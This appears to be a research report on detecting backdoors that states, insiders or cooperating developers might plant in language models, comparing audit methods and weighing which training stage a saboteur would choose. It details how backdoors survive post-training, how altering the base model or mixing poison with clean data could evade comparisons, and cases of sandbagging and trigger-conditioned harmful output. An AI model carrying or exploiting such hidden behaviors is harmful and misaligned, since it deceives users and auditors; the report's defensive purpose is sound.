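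Kempf and colleagues show that comparing models' answers can turn up side effects of fine-tuning and miss the behavior it was meant to add. In February 2026 they collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions into general claims. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, this method correctly found that the model gave harmful advice, although the claim applied to only 3.4 percent of the 500 prompts set aside for checking. For a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, the method missed the assumption and instead reported shorter, less detailed answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

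Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that none of the model's answers in the test stated the assumption, so a better way of summarizing them would not have helped. Few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to state it, and even on such prompts it does so only rarely and inconsistently. The researchers think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption, though perplexity differencing, which uses both models' probabilities, did little better on a model with the same behavior.

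The choice of text matters even for methods that don't need the full behavior to appear. Kocher and colleagues tested their method on a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training rewards answers, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained to hide those beliefs. Tokens on the method's list corresponded to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief was about using color words in Spanish, and the colors appeared only when they ran the models on Spanish or multilingual text. They also knew all 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" near the top of a list would know that something odd had happened, but might need a long time to work out what it was.

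None of these results measures how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behavior, so an agent that always suspects something is always right, and it can make ten guesses without penalty. Petrowitsch and colleagues say their scoring system for backdoored models is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise that did include clean models. Auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, and on which tests, when two were sandbagging and three were harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

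## What the comparison misses when the base already carries the behavior

When a saboteur poisons the pretraining data, the base model that the auditor uses for comparison also carries the backdoor, so subtracting its weights from the chat model's reveals almost nothing about the backdoor. The two models' outputs can still differ, because post-training may make the chat model respond to the trigger far more often than the base does. But the auditor would have to type the trigger to see that difference, and would then probably blame post-training for it. Several methods don't use the base model, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

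### What cancels in the weights

Post-training could still leave some trace of the backdoor in W_chat − W_base, but the results of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggest that an auditor would learn little from it. The agents in that paper learned a command containing the address of the attacker's server, which appeared in the poisoned pretraining documents but not in the clean post-training data. An attempt counted as a success only if the command had the right address, so the finished agents must have learned it in pretraining.

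The researchers also put an unpoisoned base model of each size through the same post-training. The resulting agents never wrote the planted command, with or without the trigger. Clean post-training therefore does not produce the backdoor by itself, so an auditor who subtracted the poisoned base from the poisoned agent would mainly see the effects of ordinary training in terminal commands, conversation and safety.

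Clean fine-tuning might still have strengthened the link between the file path and the command, and ΔW would then include that change. The researchers did not compare any base with the agent built from it, so we can only infer from their results what a comparison would find.

A trigger planted by fine-tuning is much easier to expose this way than one already in the base. Khilar applied the vocabulary ranking to six trigger phrases fine-tuned into a model with 360 million parameters. With two of the three baselines, the top-ranked word or word fragment came from the trigger phrase in all six cases, and with the third it did in four. Fine-tuning had to teach those models the response to the trigger. A model with a poisoned base has already learned it, and post-training on clean data should do little to change how the model treats the trigger's tokens. The ranking would probably bring up words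 from the clean data instead.

### What the outputs would show

A backdoor already in the base model cancels out less neatly when comparing outputs than when comparing weights. In the agent experiments, the backdoor became much more active after clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the file path, for example, the planted command appeared in 14.1 percent of attempts, up from 0.1 percent.

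Suppose an auditor gives three prompts to the 4-billion-parameter base model and to the finished agent:

- **Ordinary request:** in the chat format, a user asks for a command that lists recently changed log files.
- **Trigger in plain text:** an unfinished setup note mentions a file whose path contains the company's name and stops just before the next step.
- **Trigger in the chat format:** a user asks the agent to set up a server from a file with that kind of path.

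The percentages in the table come from the experiment. The entries about activations are guesses, and so is the plain-text row, because the researchers did not report a test of this kind.

| Prompt | Base model | Chat model | Difference in outputs | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Rarely a usable answer | Usually a terminal command | Skill at answering requests | Chat format and terminal commands |
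| Trigger in plain text | Probably the planted command | Probably the planted command | Little or none | Probably small |
| Trigger in the chat format | Planted command in about 4% of attempts | Planted command in about 51% of attempts | Large | Chat format mixed with the planted response |

A weight comparison gives the same result in all three cases because it doesn't use a prompt. The plain-text prompt resembles the poisoned documents, many of which were written as commit messages and other technical notes, so the base should be able to continue it without training on the chat format.

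The base and chat models respond very differently to the chat-format prompt, which wrongly suggests that the behavior came from post-training. The auditor also doesn't need the base model to discover the problem, since the chat model's answer contains an attempt to run a program from an unknown server.

Finding such a prompt is the hard part, because an auditor who didn't already know the path would have to include something similar by luck.

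### An unrelated reference model

A poisoned base is a poor reference for perplexity differencing because it also assigns the planted text a high probability. Suppose the planted command is 20 tokens long, with two tokens that begin it, ten for the server's address and eight for everything else. The probabilities below are invented, but the perplexities follow from them by the usual formula.

| Model | Each of the first 2 tokens | Each of the 10 address tokens | Each of the 8 other tokens | Perplexity |
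|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect chat model | 50% | 90% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Its poisoned base | 1% | 90% | 90% | 1.7 |
| Unrelated clean model | 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 52 |

The poisoned base assigns a low probability to the start of the command, but after that it predicts the address almost as well as the chat model does. The difference in perplexity is only about 0.6, less than an ordinary sentence might produce, so the command would be far down the auditor's list. With the unrelated model as the reference, the difference is about 51 and the command would be near the top.

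The developers of perplexity differencing tried this substitution in AuditBench with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with a tenth of the suspects' parameters. The investigating agent still did better than with any tool AuditBench had previously tested, and the method helped with largely the same behaviors. In their tests, unrelated reference models exposed planted behavior nearly as often as the model from before fine-tuning, which remained the best choice.

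All of the planted behaviors in these tests came from fine-tuning, so the result shows that an auditor can do without a clean base, but not that the method finds poison from pretraining. The method also works only if the behavior appears when the suspect continues an unrelated opening. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents showed the behavior at most 0.06 percent of the time. At that rate, 10,000 continuations would contain about six examples, and openings from random web pages would probably produce fewer. An auditor could generate millions of continuations, but it is unknown whether the command would ever appear.

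Comparing the model with an unrelated reference model also turns up differences that have nothing to do with sabotage. An American reference would presumably turn up even more of the Chinese legal and political language that appeared when Qwen was compared with its own base.

The reference model may also be poisoned. A state that publishes poisoned text on the open web can't choose which developers collect it, and many of them use the same public archives. If the suspect and the unrelated reference model both trained on that text, both could assign the planted command a high probability. A reference trained before the text appeared would avoid this problem, but its predictions about recent events would also differ from the suspect's.

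### Building a reference from the suspect

An auditor can also train a clean model to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The imitation has no reason to learn the backdoor if none of those prompts comes near the trigger. They then score any new prompt x by adding up the remaining distance between the two models' activations across all layers l:

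s(x) = Σ_l | h_l,reference(x) − h_l,suspect(x) |

On high-scoring prompts, the suspect does something the imitation did not learn. A second score uses the angle between the activations instead of the distance.

One of the backdoors resembles something a state might want. It slanted the model's answers politically only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On the second score, triggered prompts were 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly met the condition were 3.7 above. Such near misses can help an auditor find the trigger. For a backdoor activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggered prompts were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but near misses were again only 3.7 above.

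The auditor still needs prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that hadn't been told about any backdoor. However, the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That assumption is fair for a trigger like Harry Potter, but much less so for a string of rare characters.

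They planted or obtained backdoors from several kinds of post-training, but none from pretraining. The method should depend less on the training stage than a comparison with the base does, as long as the anchor is unrelated to the suspect model. If the auditor used the suspect's own poisoned base as the anchor, the imitation would start with the backdoor, and training on ordinary prompts might not remove it.

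Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which may have come from pretraining, post-training or both. The distance score ranked the relevant prompt groups better than chance, at 0.54, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averaged 0.16. This test is closer to the auditor's case because the researchers did not plant the behavior. But censorship on well-known topics is easy to provoke, and they did not have to discover a secret trigger.

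### Comparing Chinese and American models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares models from different developers directly. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a list of features, which are recurring patterns in two models' activations, and uses them to reconstruct those activations. The researchers reserved part of the list for features that only one of the models could use. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats, then amplified or suppressed individual features to see how the model's answers changed.

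The first comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda, and suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully. Narrower features covered the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which made it describe the United States as superior to other countries.

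The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another feature for party alignment in the Chinese model and one in OpenAI's model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had expected the political features but not the copyright one, so the method can find a behavior that nobody was looking for.

The two findings about party alignment are not independent, because DeepSeek built its model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base. The feature may already have been in that base, and if so, comparing either chat model with the base could have missed it. Both companies might instead have added the behavior in later training.

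None of these models had a known backdoor, so the experiment did not test whether a crosscoder can find one, whatever stage it was planted at. The political features concern subjects that often come up in web text and chats. A crosscoder would have much less chance to learn a feature that is active only after a rare trigger, since the trigger might never occur in the crosscoder's training text. The broad feature for party alignment appeared in every run, but the features for American exceptionalism and narrower Chinese topics did not. Most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and the researchers recommend the method only as a first screening.

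### Scanners that need no clean model

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses only the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write the rest, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole training examples, with the trigger in them. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the recurring pieces of text.

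It tests each piece by placing it before ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's next words more predictable and quite different from its normal answer. It also changes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the scanner computes

A = 1 / ((N − X) × X) × Σ_(i>X) Σ_(j≤X) a_ij

where a_ij is the average attention that token i gives to token j. A low value means that the words of the prompt mostly ignore the candidate. That pattern is strongest in models that always give the same reply after the trigger, because the rest of the prompt no longer matters. The scanner combines this value with the changes in output to rank the candidates.

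The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms.

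Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume the backdoor was learned through supervised fine-tuning, though they mention poisoned web pages as one possible attack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed responses and has more trouble with open-ended ones such as insecure code. The tests therefore leave out poisoned pretraining data and the more flexible behavior a state might prefer.

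The first step is the most likely to fail on pretraining poison. The marker before a user's message appears mostly in post-training examples, so prompting with it makes the model more likely to repeat those examples. In the agent experiments, the more effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose without the marker. Leakage isn't guaranteed even after fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

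An auditor could adapt the idea by having the base model write whole documents without a prompt, though nobody appears to have tried this. If the model produced each kind of text about as often as it appeared in its training data, a model trained on 0.1 percent poison would produce roughly one poisoned document in a thousand. With the same 100 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 32 trillion, the rate would be about one in 320,000. A million samples would then contain about three poisoned documents, and the auditor would have to notice that three unremarkable technical notes shared an obscure address.

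Other tests of scanners have the same gap. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government research program that built poisoned language models by training them on altered instruction data. Early triggers in its text models were very easy to detect because, once a trigger's first token appeared, the model gave the remaining tokens an extremely high probability. The program had to develop subtler triggers to make detection harder.

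An auditor who already fears a particular behavior, such as running programs from unknown servers, could try to work backwards to the trigger that activates it. Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted this for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

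A few models with backdoors from pretraining exist. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies Gaperon, a family with 1 to 24 billion parameters whose pretraining included triggers that switch the model to another language. The models detected the trigger in their early layers. The attention heads that handled it, small units that move information between tokens, overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the output language. So the backdoor may not have a separate mechanism that stands out when the trigger is absent.

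Such a backdoor can be easy to detect when the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined similar language-switching triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, which an auditor would not. Gaperon would still be a good first test of Microsoft's scanner and of perplexity differencing with an unrelated reference model, although a sudden change of language is much easier to notice than a flaw in a line of code.

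## Which stage each kind of saboteur would choose

An outsider who can only publish text has to aim at pretraining. An insider is limited to the data their job covers. Post-training data gives them the most control, but mid-training data is safer if someone is likely to compare the chat model with its base. Company management can use any stage. It would probably develop the behavior by fine-tuning, where it has the most control, and then make sure the published base model carried it too. These judgments rest mostly on experiments and threat assessments. The nearest real precedent is political censorship in Chinese models, which differs from sabotage because the state demands it openly.

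### The three positions compared

| | Outsider who publishes text | Insider | Cooperating management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages within reach | Pretraining, and later stages only if the developer adopts a poisoned public dataset | Whatever the person's job covers | All, plus the choice of which checkpoints to publish |
| Precision | Low so far, beyond simple fixed responses | High in fine-tuning data, lower in pretraining data | High |
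| Testing before release | Only on the state's own models | On trial checkpoints, at some risk of notice | Unrestricted |
| People in the company who must know | None | One, or several for reinforcement learning | A few managers and engineers |
| Developer's training to survive | All of post-training | Everything after the stage the person can reach | None, if the behavior goes in last |
| Exposure to comparison with the base | Low | High in post-training, low before it | Low if the published base carries the behavior, otherwise high |

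Another advantage of publishing text is that the state doesn't have to bet on one company. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open models and warn that the set of leading models could change within months. A state that spent years placing someone in one company might end up with a backdoor in a model that few people still used. Text on the public web could reach several developers at once, including some in the state's own country, so the trigger would have to be something that occurs mainly at the target, like the company's file path in the agent experiments.

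A state can also combine positions. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of pretraining engineers at an American company. The officers study the company's data filters, then fill public code repositories with text that will pass them. Because they never touch the training data directly, the company's records of who added what would look normal. Studying the filters removes much of the uncertainty an outsider would have about filtering, but the officers still can't test the backdoor unless they can also run the company's unfinished checkpoints.

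Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the backdoor could require two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a name that would not come up in a laboratory. The aim is to keep it inactive during the company's own tests. Fine-tuning suits this design better than web text does, because a saboteur can write examples that contain only one of the triggers and show the model behaving normally.

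An insider has more to lose than the state does. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider to face criminal prosecution if caught, while a foreign government would face diplomatic consequences and perhaps retaliation. They also note that junior engineers have direct access to data and weights, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. A small change to a fine-tuning dataset would look like part of a junior engineer's ordinary work.

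Reviewing that dataset may protect the company less than it seems. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning a model on a few poisoned examples alone could fail to create a backdoor, but mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format created a reliable one. They explain that the poisoned examples alone don't show the model which feature should activate the behavior. Suppose every poisoned example is a coding question that mentions a certain ministry and gets a flawed answer. The model might connect the flaws with coding questions in general. Adding clean coding questions with sound answers rules that out and leaves the ministry as the trigger.

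A reviewer who judges examples one at a time, as the monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment did, could therefore underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset. The result also helps an insider who controls only part of the data, because colleagues' clean examples may contribute to the hidden behavior. But it makes small trials less reliable, since poisoned examples that fail on their own may work in the full mixture.

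Some poisoned data is hard to recognize. Banerjee and Aarne cite a technique called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned samples a language model failed to filter out even when told exactly how the attack worked. If an insider could use such a technique on a large model, the company's best protection would be its records of where each dataset came from.

### Published judgments of plausibility

Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned pretraining data and poisoned post-training data as the two main routes. They consider pretraining data easier to poison, since an outsider can publish text, but call the attack "spray and pray" because the attacker has so little control over what happens next. Poisoning post-training data normally requires inside access, but they think it may succeed more often because an insider can study the filters. They rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately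 likely, and note that the two overlap when a state recruits an employee.

One of the two had been more skeptical of pretraining in 2025, when he rated several ways of making a model secretly loyal to someone:

| Method | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| Poisoning pretraining data | Low |
| Fine-tuning in the style of *Sleeper Agents* | Medium |
| Passing on a loyalty through unrelated-looking text written by a loyal model | Medium |
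| Corrupting the human ratings used in reinforcement learning | Low |
| Altering the written principles that a model uses to grade answers | High |
| Having an automated AI researcher develop a new method | Very high |

These ratings concern sophisticated loyalties, in which the model works out when and how to help its master. He thought poisoned pretraining data could probably plant basic backdoors, so the low rating doesn't apply to a backdoor that gives a fixed response to a trigger.

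He gave fine-tuning a medium rating mainly because he thought it would be hard to get a company to adopt the altered model as its main one. An insider would have to tamper with stored weights or persuade colleagues that the altered model was better. Management has no such problem, since it decides which model to release. Cost was a minor factor. He estimated that a simple backdoor in the style of *Sleeper Agents* took about 10 million tokens, or about $30 at the price OpenAI charged for fine-tuning GPT-4.1. Even if a sophisticated loyalty took a hundred times as many tokens, it would cost about $3,000.

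One of his reasons for rating pretraining low was that later training might remove the loyalty. The October 2026 agent experiments weaken this reason more than his others, because a backdoor survived every common kind of post-training, although the amount of reinforcement learning was small.

Another of his reasons was that someone might easily notice the poison, which he guessed might have to make up 0.01 percent of the pretraining data to create a sophisticated loyalty. The experiments do little to weaken this argument. Their main runs used ten times that share to plant a much simpler behavior, and that behavior almost never appeared in the single run at 0.01 percent. But the most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter might miss it, though the researchers did not test this.

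He also doubted that a model could take on a sophisticated loyalty during pretraining, when it still understands so little. The experiments did not test this, since they planted only a fixed command. Banerjee and Aarne express a similar doubt, because a sophisticated loyalty may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. His remaining reason was that an early insertion gives colleagues more chances to find it. The experiments did not test this either, since they involved no colleagues who were looking for one.

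The experiments also weaken the objection that poisoning pretraining data is imprecise, at least for simple backdoors. The poisoned documents used none of the chat format that the developer later adopted, yet the finished agents still responded to the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the 4-billion-parameter agents responded about equally often to file paths that had appeared in the poison and to new ones containing the same company name (92.2 and 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, with 32 attempts at each prompt). The attacker therefore didn't need to know the developer's training methods or predict the exact path a victim would use, though an outsider still can't ensure that the poisoned text enters the corpus.

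Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that an attacker might find it much easier to replace a company's model with a version fine-tuned to be loyal than to poison its training data. It adds that leading companies probably do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. With an open-weight model, an insider would have to make the swap before release, because afterwards anyone can compare a file with copies that others have downloaded. If the insider replaced only the chat model, the published base would remain clean, and comparing the two would show the whole change.

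### When the developer cooperates

Most of these assessments are about an attack on an American company that wants to prevent it. Forethought recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, stop anyone from swapping a deployed model, and audit the finished model. These measures depend on an honest developer. If management is the saboteur, it can leave the poisoned examples out of the records and approve the swap. The remaining safeguards are employees who might reveal the sabotage and outsiders who examine the weights.

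Outsiders would poison web text mainly because they can't reach anything else, but a state with management's cooperation can reach the rest of training. Spreading the behavior through trillions of tokens would make it less precise, and management could hide it from a comparison with the base model more easily by altering the base after pretraining.

The company might still prefer web text because it offers an excuse. If investigators found poison scattered through scraped pages, the company could claim that a stranger had put it there. Thousands of poisoned fine-tuning conversations in its own files would be much harder to explain. But investigators would need the training data to find either, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that developers seldom share it. The excuse would therefore help mainly after a leak or a police search, which doesn't seem enough to make up for the loss of control.

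The number of possible witnesses matters more. A final round of fine-tuning by a small team would involve the fewest people, but comparing the chat model with its base would then be most likely to expose the change. If the team put the behavior into the base before ordinary post-training, more colleagues would unknowingly work with the altered model, and one of them might notice something odd. Adding the same change to the finished base and chat models would avoid that problem, if the backdoor still worked after the transfer.

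Late post-training is the simplest choice if the state expects buyers to run only ordinary tests, but altering the base model is worth the extra work if it expects skilled auditors to compare the base and post-trained models. A cautious state would probably expect such auditors, since the methods for comparing models are public and it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Users often fine-tune open models after release. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63 percent of new derived models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, were based on Chinese models. A backdoor inserted after the developer's post-training doesn't have to survive it, but may still have to survive a user's fine-tuning. No experiment discussed so far shows whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive that fine-tuning better than one planted at the end.

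A cooperating developer might also decide it doesn't need a backdoor if its model is already easy to hijack. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

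A state could exploit that weakness by placing instructions in an email or on a web page, and nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had left the model vulnerable on purpose. But every other attacker could do the same. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be harder for others to use, and it would become more attractive as ordinary attacks stopped working. Ordinary attacks may already be failing against some models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against this newer Chinese open model, although attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for it sometimes did.

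### Political censorship as a precedent

China openly requires companies offering public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". This makes censorship the best-documented example of a state shaping how language models behave under particular conditions. If developers add censorship in post-training, that shows they find such behavior convenient to control at that stage, but not necessarily that they would hide something there.

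The most direct evidence about the stage comes from Haselhorst and colleagues. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to imitate its chat model, and the largest remaining difference between the two was on the group of prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics. When they repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, the difference on that group was below the average for ordinary prompts. The Qwen result is consistent with Alibaba adding the censorship in post-training, and the Llama 2 result shows that it was not a general effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

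The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek. The sensitive topics ranked in the top 5 percent of groups for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the overall ranking was only slightly better than chance. The paper is also unclear about which checkpoints it tested, calling them base models in one place but elsewhere explaining the Qwen result as a comparison between base and chat models. The Qwen result also doesn't rule out a political slant in the base model. Post-training might have strengthened an existing slant, as clean fine-tuning strengthened the planted command in the agent experiments. Haselhorst and colleagues say that comparing a base model with its chat model can't establish whether anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

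The paper that introduced perplexity differencing reports a similar trace in a Qwen3-4B chat model compared with its base. Among the chat model's continuations, the one ranked sixth described something as illegal and in violation of "Chinese regulations and values", then recommended healthier subjects such as science and education. The one ranked 51st described China's commitment to peaceful development. The chat model learned this language, or became more likely to use it, after the base stage.

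They did not see the same pattern in the other Qwen models they tested. Alibaba may have trained those models differently, or their political behavior may have appeared only when someone raised a political subject. The second explanation seems likely for at least some of them, since other researchers have found political features in Qwen models by other means. If so, the method missed a behavior that the company had little reason to hide, and a secret behavior with a rarer trigger would be even harder to detect.

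Studies of finished models suggest how a saboteur might divide the work between training stages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examines models that all detect the same political content but respond to it very differently. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording became more extreme.

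Models plausibly learn to recognize political subjects from ordinary pretraining text and learn how to respond to them in later training. A saboteur could then choose a condition that every base model already recognizes, such as a country or an institution, and use post-training only to attach a response. But the study compares finished models, so it can't show when each one learned its response.

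Pretraining may also contribute to the political slant, even without secret poisoning. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media and estimates how much of the web data for language models comes from such outlets. In Uyghur, the share is as high as 17.8 percent, far more than the 0.1 percent in the poisoning experiments, although Uyghur text makes up very little of a typical corpus. A government that dominates publishing in a small language may already influence what models learn in it, including models built abroad.

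That influence would already be in the base model, so comparing the base with the chat model would not isolate it. It might also affect an American reference model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that one non-Chinese model, Amazon's Nova, reacted strongly and specifically to the Chinese Communist Party, and suggests patterns in its training data as a possible cause. However, a large amount of state media in a corpus doesn't prove a large effect on the model's answers. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on unrelated data removed most of a planted preference for one company over another.

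### Why censorship says little about covert sabotage

A developer that must censor its model has no reason to hide the censorship from the state, which wants to see that the model complies. The censorship must work reliably, however a user words the question, and the developer must be able to change the rules when politics changes. Post-training suits both needs well. A saboteur wants the behavior to appear rarely and wants nobody else to see it, so the stage a company uses for censorship may be a poor guide to the stage it would use for a backdoor.

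Anyone can also find censorship by asking about likely subjects, although a careless test will underestimate it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave four Chinese models the same requests about collective action while changing the country involved. In Chinese, 23 percent of answers to political requests were deflections that sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help instead of refusing outright, compared with 2 percent in English. A test in English, or one that counted only refusals, would have missed much of this behavior. A backdoor would be harder to find because the tester would not know which subject to ask about.

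Censorship shows that a government can get several companies to build political conditions into their models. It doesn't show that those companies would agree to harm their customers in secret, which would expose them to much greater losses if anyone found out. It also doesn't show that they could keep the secret, since they never had to hide the censorship.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This resembles a backdoor, with a political trigger and a harmful response. But CrowdStrike did not establish that anyone had planted the behavior, and it could be an unintended side effect of political training. A saboteur would also be unwise to choose such a trigger, because politically sensitive words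 are among the first things an American tester would try.

Running the same coding prompts on the base model and any intermediate checkpoints could help show when the pattern arose. If it appeared only after political fine-tuning, a side effect would be more likely, though someone could still have trained it in deliberately. If the base model already wrote worse code, the cause might be its pretraining data.

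US government tests have focused on other risks. In 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It also reports results on performance, cost, hijacking and jailbreaks, but does not mention any search for hidden triggers.

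The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used weights that CAISI downloaded and ran on its own servers, so nothing Z.ai adds to its online service could affect the results. The assessment covered general capabilities, hacking skills, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. It lists no test for political narratives, hidden triggers or differences from the base model. A good result on these tests is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

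Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening, but their only example from outside the laboratory is the disputed jailbreak of DeepSeek R1 by Pliny the Liberator, a private researcher. Because their report urges the American government to act, they would have had good reason to mention a confirmed backdoor planted by a state, and the lack of one in the report suggests that they knew of none. This is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a state that had succeeded would keep quiet and the published government tests did not check for one.

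## How much the comparison is worth to an auditor

A comparison with the base model that finds no sign of tampering should lower an auditor's suspicion, but by less than published detection rates suggest, because the saboteur may have acted at a training stage where the comparison detects little. With the numbers used below, a 5 percent suspicion of sabotage falls to 2.5 or 3.7 percent, depending on which stage saboteurs prefer. If saboteurs expect the test and can alter the base model, most of the benefit disappears. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows how often states sabotage models or which stage they choose.

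### What a clean result leaves

The sensitivity of a test is the share of sabotaged models that it detects. For a comparison with the base, it depends on where the behavior entered:

sensitivity = P_post × D_post + P_base × D_base

Given that the model is sabotaged, P_post is the chance that a saboteur added the behavior in post-training, and P_base is the chance that the published base already has it, whether from web text, mid-training or a late alteration. The two add up to 1. D_post and D_base are the corresponding detection rates.

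Suppose D_post is 0.7 and D_base is 0.1. If 70 percent of saboteurs use post-training, the sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. If 30 percent do, it is 0.28. The table applies both sensitivities to 10,000 imaginary models, 5 percent of which have a hidden backdoor, and assumes the comparison never flags a clean model.

| Illustrative numbers | Post-training has a 70% share | Post-training has a 30% share |
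|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 500 | 500 |
| Detected | 260 | 140 |
| Missed, added in post-training | 105 | 45 |
| Missed, already in the base | 135 | 315 |
| Models with a clean result | 9,740 | 9,860 |
| Chance that one of these hides a backdoor | 2.5% | 3.7% |

A clean result also shifts suspicion toward the base. In the first case, the base accounts for 30 percent of all backdoors but 56 percent of those the test misses (135 of 240). In the second, its share rises from 70 to about 88 percent.

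Better detection in post-training helps only to the extent that saboteurs use that stage. If D_post were 0.95, the remaining suspicion would be 1.6 percent in the first case but still 3.3 percent in the second.

The 0.7 used for D_post is close to the best average in AuditBench's blind tests, and it may be too high for a careful attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues built models in which triggered examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, and they warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune with little poison, the strongest weight changes would mostly reflect the legitimate data. If D_post were 0.3, a clean result would leave 3.8 percent even if post-training had a 70 percent share.

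### What false alarms change

Suppose the comparison also flags 10 percent of clean models. If post-training's share is 70 percent, a clean result then leaves a 2.7 percent chance of a backdoor instead of 2.5 percent, so it is almost as informative as before. An alarm is far less informative, because the auditor would flag 950 clean models along with the 260 backdoored ones, and only about one alarm in five would be correct. If post-training's share is 30 percent, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

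The general formula, with π for the initial suspicion, S for the sensitivity and α for the false-alarm rate, is

remaining suspicion = π(1 − S) / [π(1 − S) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

When α equals S, the test flags clean and backdoored models equally often, and a clean result leaves the suspicion where it was.

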